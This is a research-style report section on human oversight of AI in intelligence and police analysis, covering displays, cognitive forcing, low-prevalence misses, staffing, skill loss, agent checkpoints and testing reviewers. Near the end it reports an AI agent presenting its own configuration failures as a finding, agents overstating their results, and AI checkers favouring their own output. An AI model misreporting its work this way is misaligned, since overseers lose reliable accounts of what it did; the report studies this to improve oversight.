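Detroit police had months to check Robert Williams's alibi before they arrested him, but didn't. A service can't make every reviewer curious, but it designs the screen, sets the number of cases per day, and chooses whether reviewers still practise the work without software. These choices do much to determine whether a reviewer finds an error.

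### What to put on the screen

A tool that flags an account can show Rosa a verdict, a confidence score, a written explanation, or only the records it found. Jain and colleagues compared such displays in the fact-checking study that also tested routing. A separate group of about 70 people used each display. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was lowest.

| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
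|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better than no help | Worse than no help |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse than no help |
| All of these and a confidence score | 84% | Worse than no help |
| Two opposing explanations | No clear change | No clear change |

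Only the quotations helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. Raw search results made little difference, so the useful part of the AI's work was picking out the relevant passages. But when Jain and colleagues repeated the test with more practised reviewers, the quotations no longer improved accuracy, and reviewers were less accurate with the fullest display than with no help. A service should therefore retest its displays as its reviewers improve.

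For Rosa, this suggests a screen that shows the calls and journeys behind a flag, without a score or a label such as "courier". She also needs to be able to search for other records, because the tool may have selected only those that support the flag.

Written explanations have a poor record of helping people judge an AI's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports on 208 people who checked claims with an AI's help. Without an explanation, they relied on 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. With an explanation of the verdict, the figures were 76% and 39%, and with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, they were 71% and 32%. The differences are small, and both figures rose with the first type of explanation and fell with the second. If the explanations had any effect, they mostly changed how willing people were to accept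 advice, not how well they judged it.

Of these participants, 64% opened both source documents for every claim, and only three never opened either. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes what appears to be the same task, in which participants could open each document with one click and were instructed to disregard what they already knew. An analyst who has to request a file from another agency will probably be less thorough.

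Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, then saw the AI's answer, then saw its explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%, far below the AI's accuracy of about 76%. Seeing the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

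Explanations that make checking easy are an exception. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. Linking each tie to the sentence it came from makes checking that easy, unlike a paragraph about why Dina is probably a broker.

Long accounts of an AI's work may instead make an overseer too suspicious. Chen and colleagues reported this in September 2026 from their restaurant experiment, which used five AI models as overseers instead of people. The models wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations that came without an account of the checking and 60% of those that came with a detailed one, while catching almost no more errors. Two of the five models changed little. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described reduced false rejections,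 from 96% to 65% in the worst model. People may not react the same way, but labels take almost no effort to add. After a merge such as Reed and Reid, the screen should still show which original file each record came from.

### Asking for an answer first

Designers can also make reviewers think before they accept the AI's advice, a method called cognitive forcing. Usually, reviewers must give their own answer before they see the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the research, lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that helped people rely on AI appropriately. It lists several kinds of explanation and displays of the AI's uncertainty as having no effect.

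Cognitive forcing has limits, though. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), it reduced but did not eliminate reliance on wrong advice, and it helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias in psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users have often found the most effective methods the most frustrating.

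In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements, with advice from a fictitious AI that was wrong in the last of three cases. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the advice were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the advice first. Those who had judged first then saw the advice and could revise their verdicts, after which only 43% were right. Of these 74 people, 10 accepted the AI's verdict and another 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt.

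Early advice helped in the other two cases, where it was correct. Of the people who saw the advice first, 63% were right both times, compared with 35% of those who judged unaided. Asking a reviewer to answer first therefore protects her judgement only until she sees the AI's answer. The service should save her first answer and require a reason, preferably new evidence, before she changes it.

Face matching gave a similar result. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 86 people compare faces with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one version, people first decided alone and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, not significantly different from their accuracy when they saw the advice from the start. This version also gave no warning when the person and the AI made the same mistake.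 In a separate experiment, adding a face-similarity score didn't help either.

A service could instead hide the AI's answer from everyone who judges the case. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulated this method using more than 41,000 past decisions. The method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than one person with the AI's advice, but needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

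The arrangement was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, as it was in 77% of these cases, and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It would therefore be more accurate overall only if the AI was right in more than about 53% of cases. In the search of a million accounts, only 8% of the flags were right. Each flag already counts as a vote for "target", so a single confirmation from Rosa or Sam would be enough. That is the "believe the positive" rule, which produced 190 false positives, compared with 100 for Rosa alone.

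### When real cases are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same pattern with letters, airport baggage, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards.

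*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. In many experiments, the rarity of targets alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Searchers mostly became stricter about what they called a target (a higher c), while their ability to tell targets from other items (d′) stayed about the same. Radiologists and security officers show the effect too.

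Suppose Rosa's 90% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate came from a test in which half of the flags were real. At work, only one flag in 12 is real. If she misses 30% of real flags instead of 10% because they are rarer, and her d′ stays at 2.56, her false-alarm rate drops to about 2%.

| Rosa | Targets confirmed | False positives | Real flags she clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the test mix | 81 | 100 | 9 |
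| After the shift | 63 | 21 | 27 |

Her list is now more precise. The shift is an improvement if missing a target is as bad as confirming an innocent account, but it does harm if missing a target is more than about four times as bad. The tool also protects her from the worst of the effect by raising the share of real cases from one in 10,000 to one in 12. An auditor who reads accounts the tool did not flag has no such protection, since only about one in 100,000 of those accounts is a target. By comparison, breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

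Rosa might also drift the other way. The low-prevalence effect is strongest when people learn after each case whether they were right. In some sorting experiments without that feedback, people broadened a category as its members became rarer. An analyst who rarely learns the outcome might begin to treat mildly odd travel as suspicious after a month without a courier. The service should find out which way its reviewers are drifting before it tries to correct the drift.

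Correcting the effect is difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success by scattering known targets, with feedback, through the work. This mainly improved detection of the kind of target they had planted. People who often saw a planted T got better at finding Ts, but not necessarily Os. A service that uses seeded cases, which can also measure its reviewers' performance, should therefore include every kind of target it is afraid of missing. If every seeded case is a courier who changes phones, Rosa may still overlook a courier who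 borrows his brother's phone.

### Time and repeated approvals

Attention matters as well as expectation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Breaks are a sensible response, although rested people can still be bored.

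Time pressure can make reviewers' mistakes larger without making them more frequent, so counting mistakes alone can miss its effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice about 7% of the time. This happened no more often under a time limit, but the resulting errors were larger.

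*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a different kind of tiredness, "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly authorise an AI agent's actions stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper makes an argument but reports no new measurements. Agudo and colleagues cite a possible example from Catalonia, where officials disagreed only 3.2% of the time with a program that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Just 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk reoffended. The low rate of disagreement suggests fatigue, but it also covers low-risk ratings, most of which may have been right.

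Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking for approval only where human judgement matters, and presenting related changes together. A program that proposes 300 merges could group them by the person affected and show that person's betweenness before and after. Rosa would then see that one merge creates a broker, instead of approving 300 merges one at a time. Managers can also watch for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, but if they make speed a target, reviewers may leave files open for longer.

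How much time reviewers have depends on staffing. Suppose the tool produces its 1,090 flags every week, or 218 per working day, and a proper review takes 10 minutes. Suppose also that each reviewer spends five hours of an eight-hour shift on flags and the other three on breaks, practice, feedback and meetings, and that leave and sickness take up a fifth of working days.

```
Review time per day:   218 flags × 10 minutes  = 2,180 minutes
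Reviewers on duty:     2,180 / 300             = 7.3, so 8
Reviewers employed:    7.3 / 0.8               = 9.1, so 10
```

The same sum run backwards gives the time that a smaller team can spend on each flag.

| Reviewers on duty | Minutes per flag |
|---|---|
| 8 | 11 |
| 4 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1.4 |

With eight reviewers on duty, the team can review 240 flags a day. A day with 300 flags leaves 60 unreviewed, and the team needs about three ordinary days to catch up. If the service lowers the tool's threshold to flag 95 targets instead of 90, as in the earlier example, the flags rise to about 660 a day. The service then needs 22 reviewers on duty, 14 more per shift, to confirm four or five more targets a week.

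Staffing estimates should be based on how long reviewers take on the kind of cases they will receive. Participants in the study by Jain and colleagues took about 2.4 minutes per sentence on the full set, but 4.2 minutes in later experiments that used only sentences where the AI had lower confidence. Reading the AI's material may account for part of the increase. Even so, a service that times its reviewers on ordinary cases but sends them only hard ones could have little more than half the staff it needs.

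### Keeping reviewers able to do the work

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who mainly approve an AI's work have fewer chances to look for evidence or consider alternatives. Their skill fades, and they start to judge the work by signs such as fluent writing. If developers then train the system on those approvals, it can learn to produce work that tired people approve.

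One objection is that people will adapt to overseeing agents, as they did to using search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while the work is under way. That difference explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

Some of the evidence that people lose skill when they rely on AI is indirect. Programmers report losing touch with code they must review, and one experiment found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither result shows that reviewers miss more errors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured performance more directly by looking at colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres performed without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these before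 the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed between the two periods, so loss of skill may not explain the whole drop.

By contrast, the fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues became more accurate at unaided work with practice, although people from the same pool had worked with AI displays in between. They were learning an unfamiliar task, while the doctors already knew theirs. Skill loss therefore seems to be a risk for experienced analysts who hand over work they do well, but reviewing an AI's work doesn't always cause it.

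Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. The colonoscopy and fact-checking results make that reasonable, though neither study tested whether manual practice restores lost skill. Rosa could spend a morning each week building part of a network from raw phone records, or judging old flags before seeing how the cases turned out. Cases with settled answers are best, because practice without feedback may make her more confident without making her more accurate.

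The case for rotation is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Rotation may be worth trying because attention wanders, but that doesn't show it works. Moving people between tasks can also lose knowledge, since an analyst who leaves a smuggling case after two months takes with her what she has learned about the people in it. Alternating between assisted and unassisted work on the same case avoids that loss.

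Training has somewhat more support. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' results suggest training against automation bias "could be effective". Neither study trained anyone, so both are only indirect evidence that training works. Becker and colleagues tested practice with feedback directly and found that it helped mainly with the kinds of target people had practised on. A course for Rosa should therefore use mistakes her own tool makes, such as false merges and flagging journalists because they travel like couriers. The service could train a randomly chosen half of its reviewers first, then give everyone the same new cases and compare the two groups' errors.

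## Reviewing assessments and investigations done by AI

A flag is a single claim that an account belongs to someone the service is looking for, and a reviewer can accept or reject it. A written assessment contains many claims, and it also depends on which facts the AI chose to include. Suppose an AI writes that Dina speaks to both Carl and Eva every week, that no other phone in the records connects their groups, and that police suspect both groups of dealing in stolen cars. All three statements are true, and most readers would conclude that Dina is a broker. If the AI had added that she runs a café where both groups order lunch, many would conclude that she is not.

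A reviewer can check a sentence against its source, but she will learn about the omitted café only from records that the AI did not cite. Suppose the file holds 200 short documents, the AI cites 12, and one of the other 188 mentions the café. If she reads a quarter of the uncited documents at random, she has a 25% chance of finding the one that mentions it. If four documents mention it, her chance of finding at least one is 69%.

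### Whether review leaves any time saved

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that meaningful review of AI-generated analysis takes the time that automation was meant to save. They contrast this with review of older tools built for one task, such as face matching. Such a tool produces a score with a known error rate, and the officer adds context that the tool lacked but isn't asked to check how it produced the score. A language model that summarises a case file, however, is doing the officer's own job. To find a mistake in the summary, the reviewer must either already know the right analysis, in which case she didn't need the AI, or work it out herself, which means repeating the task. Relins and Birks conclude that police should pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers can evaluate it on specific police tasks.

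Their argument is based on the nature of the work, not on measurements of how long reviews take. It is easier to test on the parts of an assessment than on the whole. The assessment in the earlier example takes 8 hours to write by hand. Suppose every claim in the AI's draft links to its source.

| Part of the work | By hand | Checking the AI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the names, dates and calls to cite | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
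| Reading the file to decide what matters | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Reaching a key judgement and setting confidence | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Writing and editing | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Total | 8 hours | 5 hours |

If we use these invented but plausible times, Relins and Birks are right about the two middle rows and wrong about the others. A reviewer can notice, without a theory of the case, that a surveillance log names a different person. If three drafts in ten still need rewriting, the average rises to 7.4 hours, and the service saves 36 minutes per assessment.

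A reviewer who checks only the linked passages, without reading the rest of the file, will finish in 2 hours. Her manager will see a saving of 6 hours instead of 3, but the extra 3 hours come from not looking for omissions. A service that reports large time savings from AI drafting should therefore say whether its reviewers still read the whole file.

Supervisors have always reviewed junior analysts' drafts without redoing them. Relins and Birks argue that this is harder to justify for a model's drafts, because the quality of a colleague's reasoning is some guide to the quality of the conclusion, whereas a model writes fluently whether or not it is right. They cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. These results are a good reason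 to ignore polish, but they don't show that a well-written draft is usually wrong. Supervisors also rely on a junior analyst's track record. A service could build a similar record for a model, task by task, though it would have to start again whenever the model changed.

Relins and Birks also cite research in which models' stated reasons often did not match what had produced their answers. A reviewer who doubts a claim should therefore check the source instead of asking the AI to explain the claim.

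### A procedure for one assessment

Suppose Rosa has to review an AI-written assessment of the car-theft network. She could work in this order:

1. Read the main records and write a key judgement of her own, before reading the AI's.
2. Split the draft into single claims. One sentence often contains two or three.
3. Trace each claim to the original record, not to a summary of it.
4. Mark each claim as a reported fact or an inference.
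5. Search the rest of the file for evidence against the main inferences.
6. Set the likelihood and the confidence herself, without using the AI's as a starting point.

For step 1 she writes: "Dina may connect the two groups, but the calls don't show why." Then she opens the draft:

> In March, Dina spoke to Carl nine times and to Eva seven times. On 14 March she met Gus at the port. Nobody else connects Carl's group with Eva's. Dina is almost certainly passing stolen cars from one group to the other.

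| Claim | What the records contain | Kind of claim | What Rosa does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina spoke to Carl nine times | Nine calls | Reported fact | Keeps it |
| Dina spoke to Eva seven times | Seven calls | Reported fact | Keeps it |
| Dina met Gus at the port | A surveillance log in which Gus meets "Dino", a crane driver | Reported fact, but false | Deletes it |
| Nobody else connects the groups | No other calls between them on the seven phones | Inference | Limits it to those phones |
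| Dina is almost certainly passing on stolen cars | Nothing that mentions cars | Inference | Reconsiders it |

The false tie would not have changed who ranks first. Adding a tie between Dina and Gus leaves Dina's betweenness at 9 and lowers Eva's from 8 to 2, because Dina can now reach Gus and Finn without her. The false tie does more damage to the argument, because the port meeting was the only evidence linking Dina to car exports. Without it, the draft contains only evidence of phone calls.

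For step 5, Rosa asks what she would expect to find if Dina were not a broker. She looks up Dina in the business register, finds the café, and goes back to the phone records. All 16 calls came between 11:30 and 12:15. The AI had counted the calls but left out the times.

The draft's "almost certainly" means 95–99% on the American agencies' official scale. Suppose Rosa had thought a broker and an innocent café owner equally likely before she saw the call times, and judges that calls like these are three times as likely to come from a café's customers. The chance that Dina is a broker is then 1 in 4, which the scale calls "unlikely". The result is no more reliable than the two guesses behind it, but a colleague can now dispute either guess. Rosa rewrites the paragraph:

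> Dina is the only recorded contact between Carl's group and Eva's, but the records cover only seven phones. She is unlikely to be passing stolen cars between them, because she owns a café and both groups spoke to her only around lunchtime. Confidence in this judgement is low, because nobody has established what the calls were about. Calls at other hours, or a link between Dina and one of the cars, would make it more likely that she is a broker.

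Her own first judgement helped because it was much weaker than the draft's, which told her which claim to examine most closely.

### What American rules require

American intelligence agencies already have standards for written assessments. The Belfer Center (2024) at Harvard traces them to a 2004 law that drew on the inquiries into the September 11 attacks and into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set them out in a directive called ICD 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine tradecraft standards. The first column of the table below paraphrases them, and the other two columns give this report's judgement of what software can do with each.

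| Standard | What software can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality of the sources | Every source has a description | Whether a source may be lying or out of date |
| Explain uncertainty | The likelihood terms come from the official scale | Whether they are the right terms |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Every sentence has a label | Whether the argument depends on an unstated assumption |
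| Analyse alternatives | The draft includes some | Whether it leaves out the most plausible one |
| Be relevant to the reader | The draft addresses the question | Whether it helps with the decision |
| Argue clearly and acknowledge contrary information | No two sentences contradict each other | Whether important contrary information is missing |
| Explain any change from earlier judgements | The draft differs from the last report | Whether new evidence justifies the change |
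| Make accurate judgements | The facts match the cited records | Whether the conclusion follows |
| Use visuals where they help | The chart matches the data | Whether the layout exaggerates someone's importance |

An AI can meet most of the requirements in the middle column and still mislead the reader. The draft about Dina used an approved likelihood term in the right kind of sentence. A reviewer applying the rule on contrary information would have caught the missing café, but only by looking for it.

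Two of ICD 203's more detailed rules are also useful outside government. Analysts may not combine a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence, because likelihood refers to the event and confidence refers to the evidence behind the judgement. Rosa's paragraph therefore uses two sentences. Analysts should also include personal information only where it serves a specific analytic purpose, so the corrected version should not mention Dino the crane driver merely because the AI confused him with Dina. ICD 203 doesn't cover purely law-enforcement information, so the car-theft detectives don't have to follow it, but a police force or a platform could adopt the same rules.

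ODNI's companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), requires a citation wherever a judgement, an estimate or a confidence level depends on a source. The citation should point to the most original usable source. For the port meeting, that is the surveillance log, not an AI's summary of it. An analyst who followed the rule would have opened the log and seen the wrong name. Agencies must also keep a record of short-lived sources, such as chat transcripts, for at least a year. The directive predates chatbots, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot exchange if a judgement depends on it.

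Neither ICD 203 nor ICD 206 mentions AI. ODNI applied them to AI in January 2025 with a third directive, ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It requires agencies to design and deploy their AI, where relevant, so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206. Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge or reject its findings. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced what they receive, unless secrecy prevents it. The directive takes its risk-management rules from NSM-25, a memorandum the White House rescinded in June 2026, so at least those parts need replacing.

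Sometimes an AI's output is the evidence, as with a machine translation or a face match. ICS 206-01, a standard from December 2024, covers this for public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that it sets out how to cite both generative AI and classification models. Pangea Research explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source, and that the analyst has to give enough detail for a reader to judge how far to trust it. The version, prompt and settings matter because changing any of them can change the answer.

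Together, the rules allow an AI to write the draft but make a named analyst responsible for every sentence. They do not specify how long the analyst should spend on the file. Nobody outside the CIA can tell how closely the agency followed them for the AI-generated report it announced in April.

### Where an agent should stop

An AI agent chooses each step of an investigation based on the last. If asked who is behind a series of car thefts, it might request Dina's phone records, merge her record with that of someone with a similar name, look up that person's relatives and write a report before anyone has seen its work. If each of 20 steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is about 67%. A reviewer who sees only the report has to work backwards through all 20 steps. Requiring a person to approve every step is not a good alternative, because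 it can cause approval fatigue.

The agent should stop for human review at the few points where a mistake would be hard to undo or where someone must be accountable for the decision.

| Checkpoint | Why the agent stops here | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Before collecting new records on a person | Deleting the records later does not undo the intrusion | The evidence connecting the person to the case, the legal authority, and less intrusive sources the agent has tried |
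| Before merging two identities | Every later step will treat two people as one | The original records side by side, and the network measures before and after |
| Before releasing anything | Readers may act on it, and the service can't recall what they have learned | Each claim with its source, and a list of what the agent searched and what it never opened |

Merges based on a unique identifier, such as a passport number, can go ahead without waiting for approval, as long as somebody audits a sample. Suppose an investigation involves 300 actions, of which 12 would collect records on new people, 5 are doubtful merges and 1 is the release of a report. A reviewer who spends 10 minutes on each of those 18 decisions needs 3 hours. Approving all 300 actions at a minute each would take 5 hours, and a minute is too short to examine any of them properly.

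Handing material to a colleague should count as "release". Relins and Birks describe an incident summary that seems merely clerical until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate concerns about a vulnerable person. A person should check the text before it goes to anyone who might act on it.

The service should enforce the checkpoints through access permissions. An agent told to ask before requesting phone records may misread that instruction, so it should have no password for the phone database and should be unable to request anything until a reviewer unlocks one person's records. When the reviewer rejects a merge, the software has to withdraw everything the agent derived from it, which is possible only if the agent's log links each conclusion to the steps behind it.

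Reviewers can also use the log to find omissions, because it shows what the agent never looked at. If the agent opened 40 of the 200 documents in the file, the reviewer can start with the other 160. The three checkpoints are based on the earlier tests of reversibility and accountability, not on experiments with agents. ICD 505 does not set any stopping points.

### How well AI does analytic work

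Research on AI in this field covers the early stages of an investigation much better than the later ones. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies, mostly about intelligence from public sources. Many dealt with collection and analysis, but few examined verification, reporting or decision support. More than twenty raised concerns about hallucination (invented output). Only one had measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated, and its 4% figure came from favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. If 4% of claims were false and the errors were independent, an assessment with 25 claims would have a 64% chance of containing at least one false claim.

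Palmieri and colleagues recommend that AI handle collection and triage while analysts keep responsibility for verification, reporting and decision support. That matches the verdicts reached earlier for most tasks, but it makes human oversight the main safeguard in exactly the stages that researchers have studied least. The review also found that researchers had tested agents only under benign conditions, although studies have shown that opponents can plant false information in the sources that agents read. (Palmieri and colleagues chose the studies by hand, so another team might have assembled a somewhat different set.)

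Test format can make AI look better than it is. On one set of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, GPT-4o scored 91% and human experts averaged 72%. A second test, modelled on analysts' workflow, required models to sort reports, research them further and write up the results. Analysts would not have accepted any model's complex descriptions of attackers or the quality of its report. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far stronger, but they still do better on well-defined questions than on open-ended work.

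The clearest evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, which are quick to check, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt and Epoch now partly automates that work.

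An AI agent that reports its own errors as findings would be dangerous in an investigation. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An agent that made the same mistake with a phone database could report that a fifth of the suspects had no contacts when its queries had failed. An investigator who sees a surprising absence of ties should check that the search worked.

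In the October tests, Fable 5.1 also struggled to choose what to include. When it had to design a graphic from examples of Epoch's style, it crammed in too much information to communicate clearly. Every figure in such a graphic could be correct, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would miss the problem. Epoch published results for newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

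Mercor, which sells expert work to AI developers, reports similar results in its *APEX Benchmarks*. The best model listed, Sonnet 5.5, scored 75.5% on tasks in banking, law and consulting that take people several hours. None of these tests involved secret reporting or sources trying to deceive the analyst, so the results may overstate how well the same models would assess a criminal network. The results also go out of date within months.

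### A second AI as the checker

An intelligence service short of reviewers may ask another AI to check the first one's work. An AI's opinion of its own work is a poor substitute for human review. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, and Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

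Models also tend to favour their own output when they judge it against others'. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that more capable models were no less biased in this way and were sometimes more so. Using a more capable model as the checker will therefore not solve the problem by itself.

Using a different company's model to check the draft and hiding who wrote it should help, but two models can still miss the same errors. Suppose the first AI makes 100 false claims and the second catches 80% of those it wouldn't have made itself. If it would have made none of them, it catches 80. If it would have made half of them, it catches 40, leaving 60 in a draft marked as checked by a second system. A checker can also be too suspicious, as the AI overseers in the restaurant experiment were.

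A second AI is better suited to answering narrow questions than to giving a general verdict. It can compare each claim with the cited passage and report whether the passage supports it, which would probably have exposed the confusion between Dina and Dino. It can also read the documents that the first AI did not cite and list any that count against the draft. Rosa would then read those herself, along with the main records. If that took her 1 hour instead of 3, the whole check would take 3 hours instead of 5, and the average including rewriting would fall from 7.4 hours to 5.4. This is the most promising answer to Relins and Birks, because it saves time on the part of the review that they are right about. It works only if the second AI recognises that a café licence matters to a car-theft case, and a service should find out how often it misses such connections before letting Rosa stop reading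 the file.

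## Testing whether human review works

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against custody photographs in a national database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test reports that if the right person's photograph is in the database, the software returns it in over 99% of searches. The test also found that the software wrongly suggests people from some demographic groups more often than others. The Home Office relies on trained users and investigating officers to catch those mistakes, but gives no error rate for these reviewers. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that officers had relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases.

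A service has to test its reviewers as well as its software, and it can't easily rely on results from elsewhere. Palmieri and colleagues found no standard test for AI in open-source intelligence, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on oversight as either conceptual or limited to artificial checking tasks. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The most demanding standard they describe is that people and AI together do better than either alone. Testing for that requires three arms, with people alone in one, AI alone in another, and both together in the third.

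### Three arms on the same cases

Suppose a platform reviews accounts that users have reported for fraud. It takes 1,000 reports from last year, of which 100 turned out to be right. An inspector could run the test like this:

1. Write down the number of cases, the cost of each kind of mistake, and the result that would count as failure. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, asks for a plan of this kind.
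2. Restore each file to what it contained on the day of the original decision, and confirm that the developers did not train the tool on these cases.
3. Run the tool on all 1,000 cases at its usual threshold.
4. Divide the reviewers at random into two groups. One group judges the first 500 cases without the tool and reviews the tool's flags among the other 500. The other group does the reverse, so nobody sees the same case twice.
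5. Keep the usual screen and daily quota.
6. Count false positives and misses separately, then apply the costs.

With the costs from the routing example (100 for a false positive, 400 for a miss and 15 for a review), the results might be:

| Arm | False positives | Misses | Cost of mistakes | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 90 | 20 | 17,000 | 0 | 17,000 |
| Reviewers alone | 45 | 30 | 16,500 | 15,000 | 31,500 |
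| Both | 30 | 25 | 13,000 | 2,550 | 15,550 |

Reviewers removed 60 of the tool's false positives and wrongly cleared 5 of the 80 real cases it had flagged. At these costs, the combination is the best of the three options. If a miss cost more than 690, the tool alone would be better, which the total number of errors would not show. Because the sample is small, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 14% of the real cases the tool flags, so a platform that cares most about misses should test more real cases.

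Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the same three arms in a working court. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, deciding whether to require cash bail, saw a risk tool's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of about 1,900 cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases where the judge hadn't seen it and 76% where the judge had, but seeing it didn't reduce the judge's mistakes. The tool alone would have done worse, mainly by requiring bail from more people who didn't need it. These results were interim, but they show that a tool can change a person's decisions without improving them.

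### Finding out the true answers

Closed cases are the easiest source of true answers. A confession or a recovered phone may settle what the reviewer had to judge. But investigators tend to close the easier cases, and mostly those that somebody had already flagged, so error rates measured on closed cases will often be too low.

For cases that remain open, the service can ask a panel of analysts to judge the whole file, including later evidence, without seeing the tool's answer or the reviewer's. Each analyst should judge the case before discussing it with the others, and should be allowed to answer "cannot tell". The medical audits that Chatrath and colleagues used had two such verdicts, one for missing data and one for medical ambiguity. The service should report how many cases the panel could not settle, since leaving them out makes the reviewers' work look easier than it is.

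Even a good panel can distort the results when real cases are rare. Suppose a panel that is right 95% of the time judges the 1,090 flags from the search of a million accounts. It would label about 86 of the 90 targets and 50 of the 1,000 innocent accounts as real. A reviewer who made no mistakes would then appear to miss 37% of the real cases, because they would correctly reject those 50 innocent accounts.

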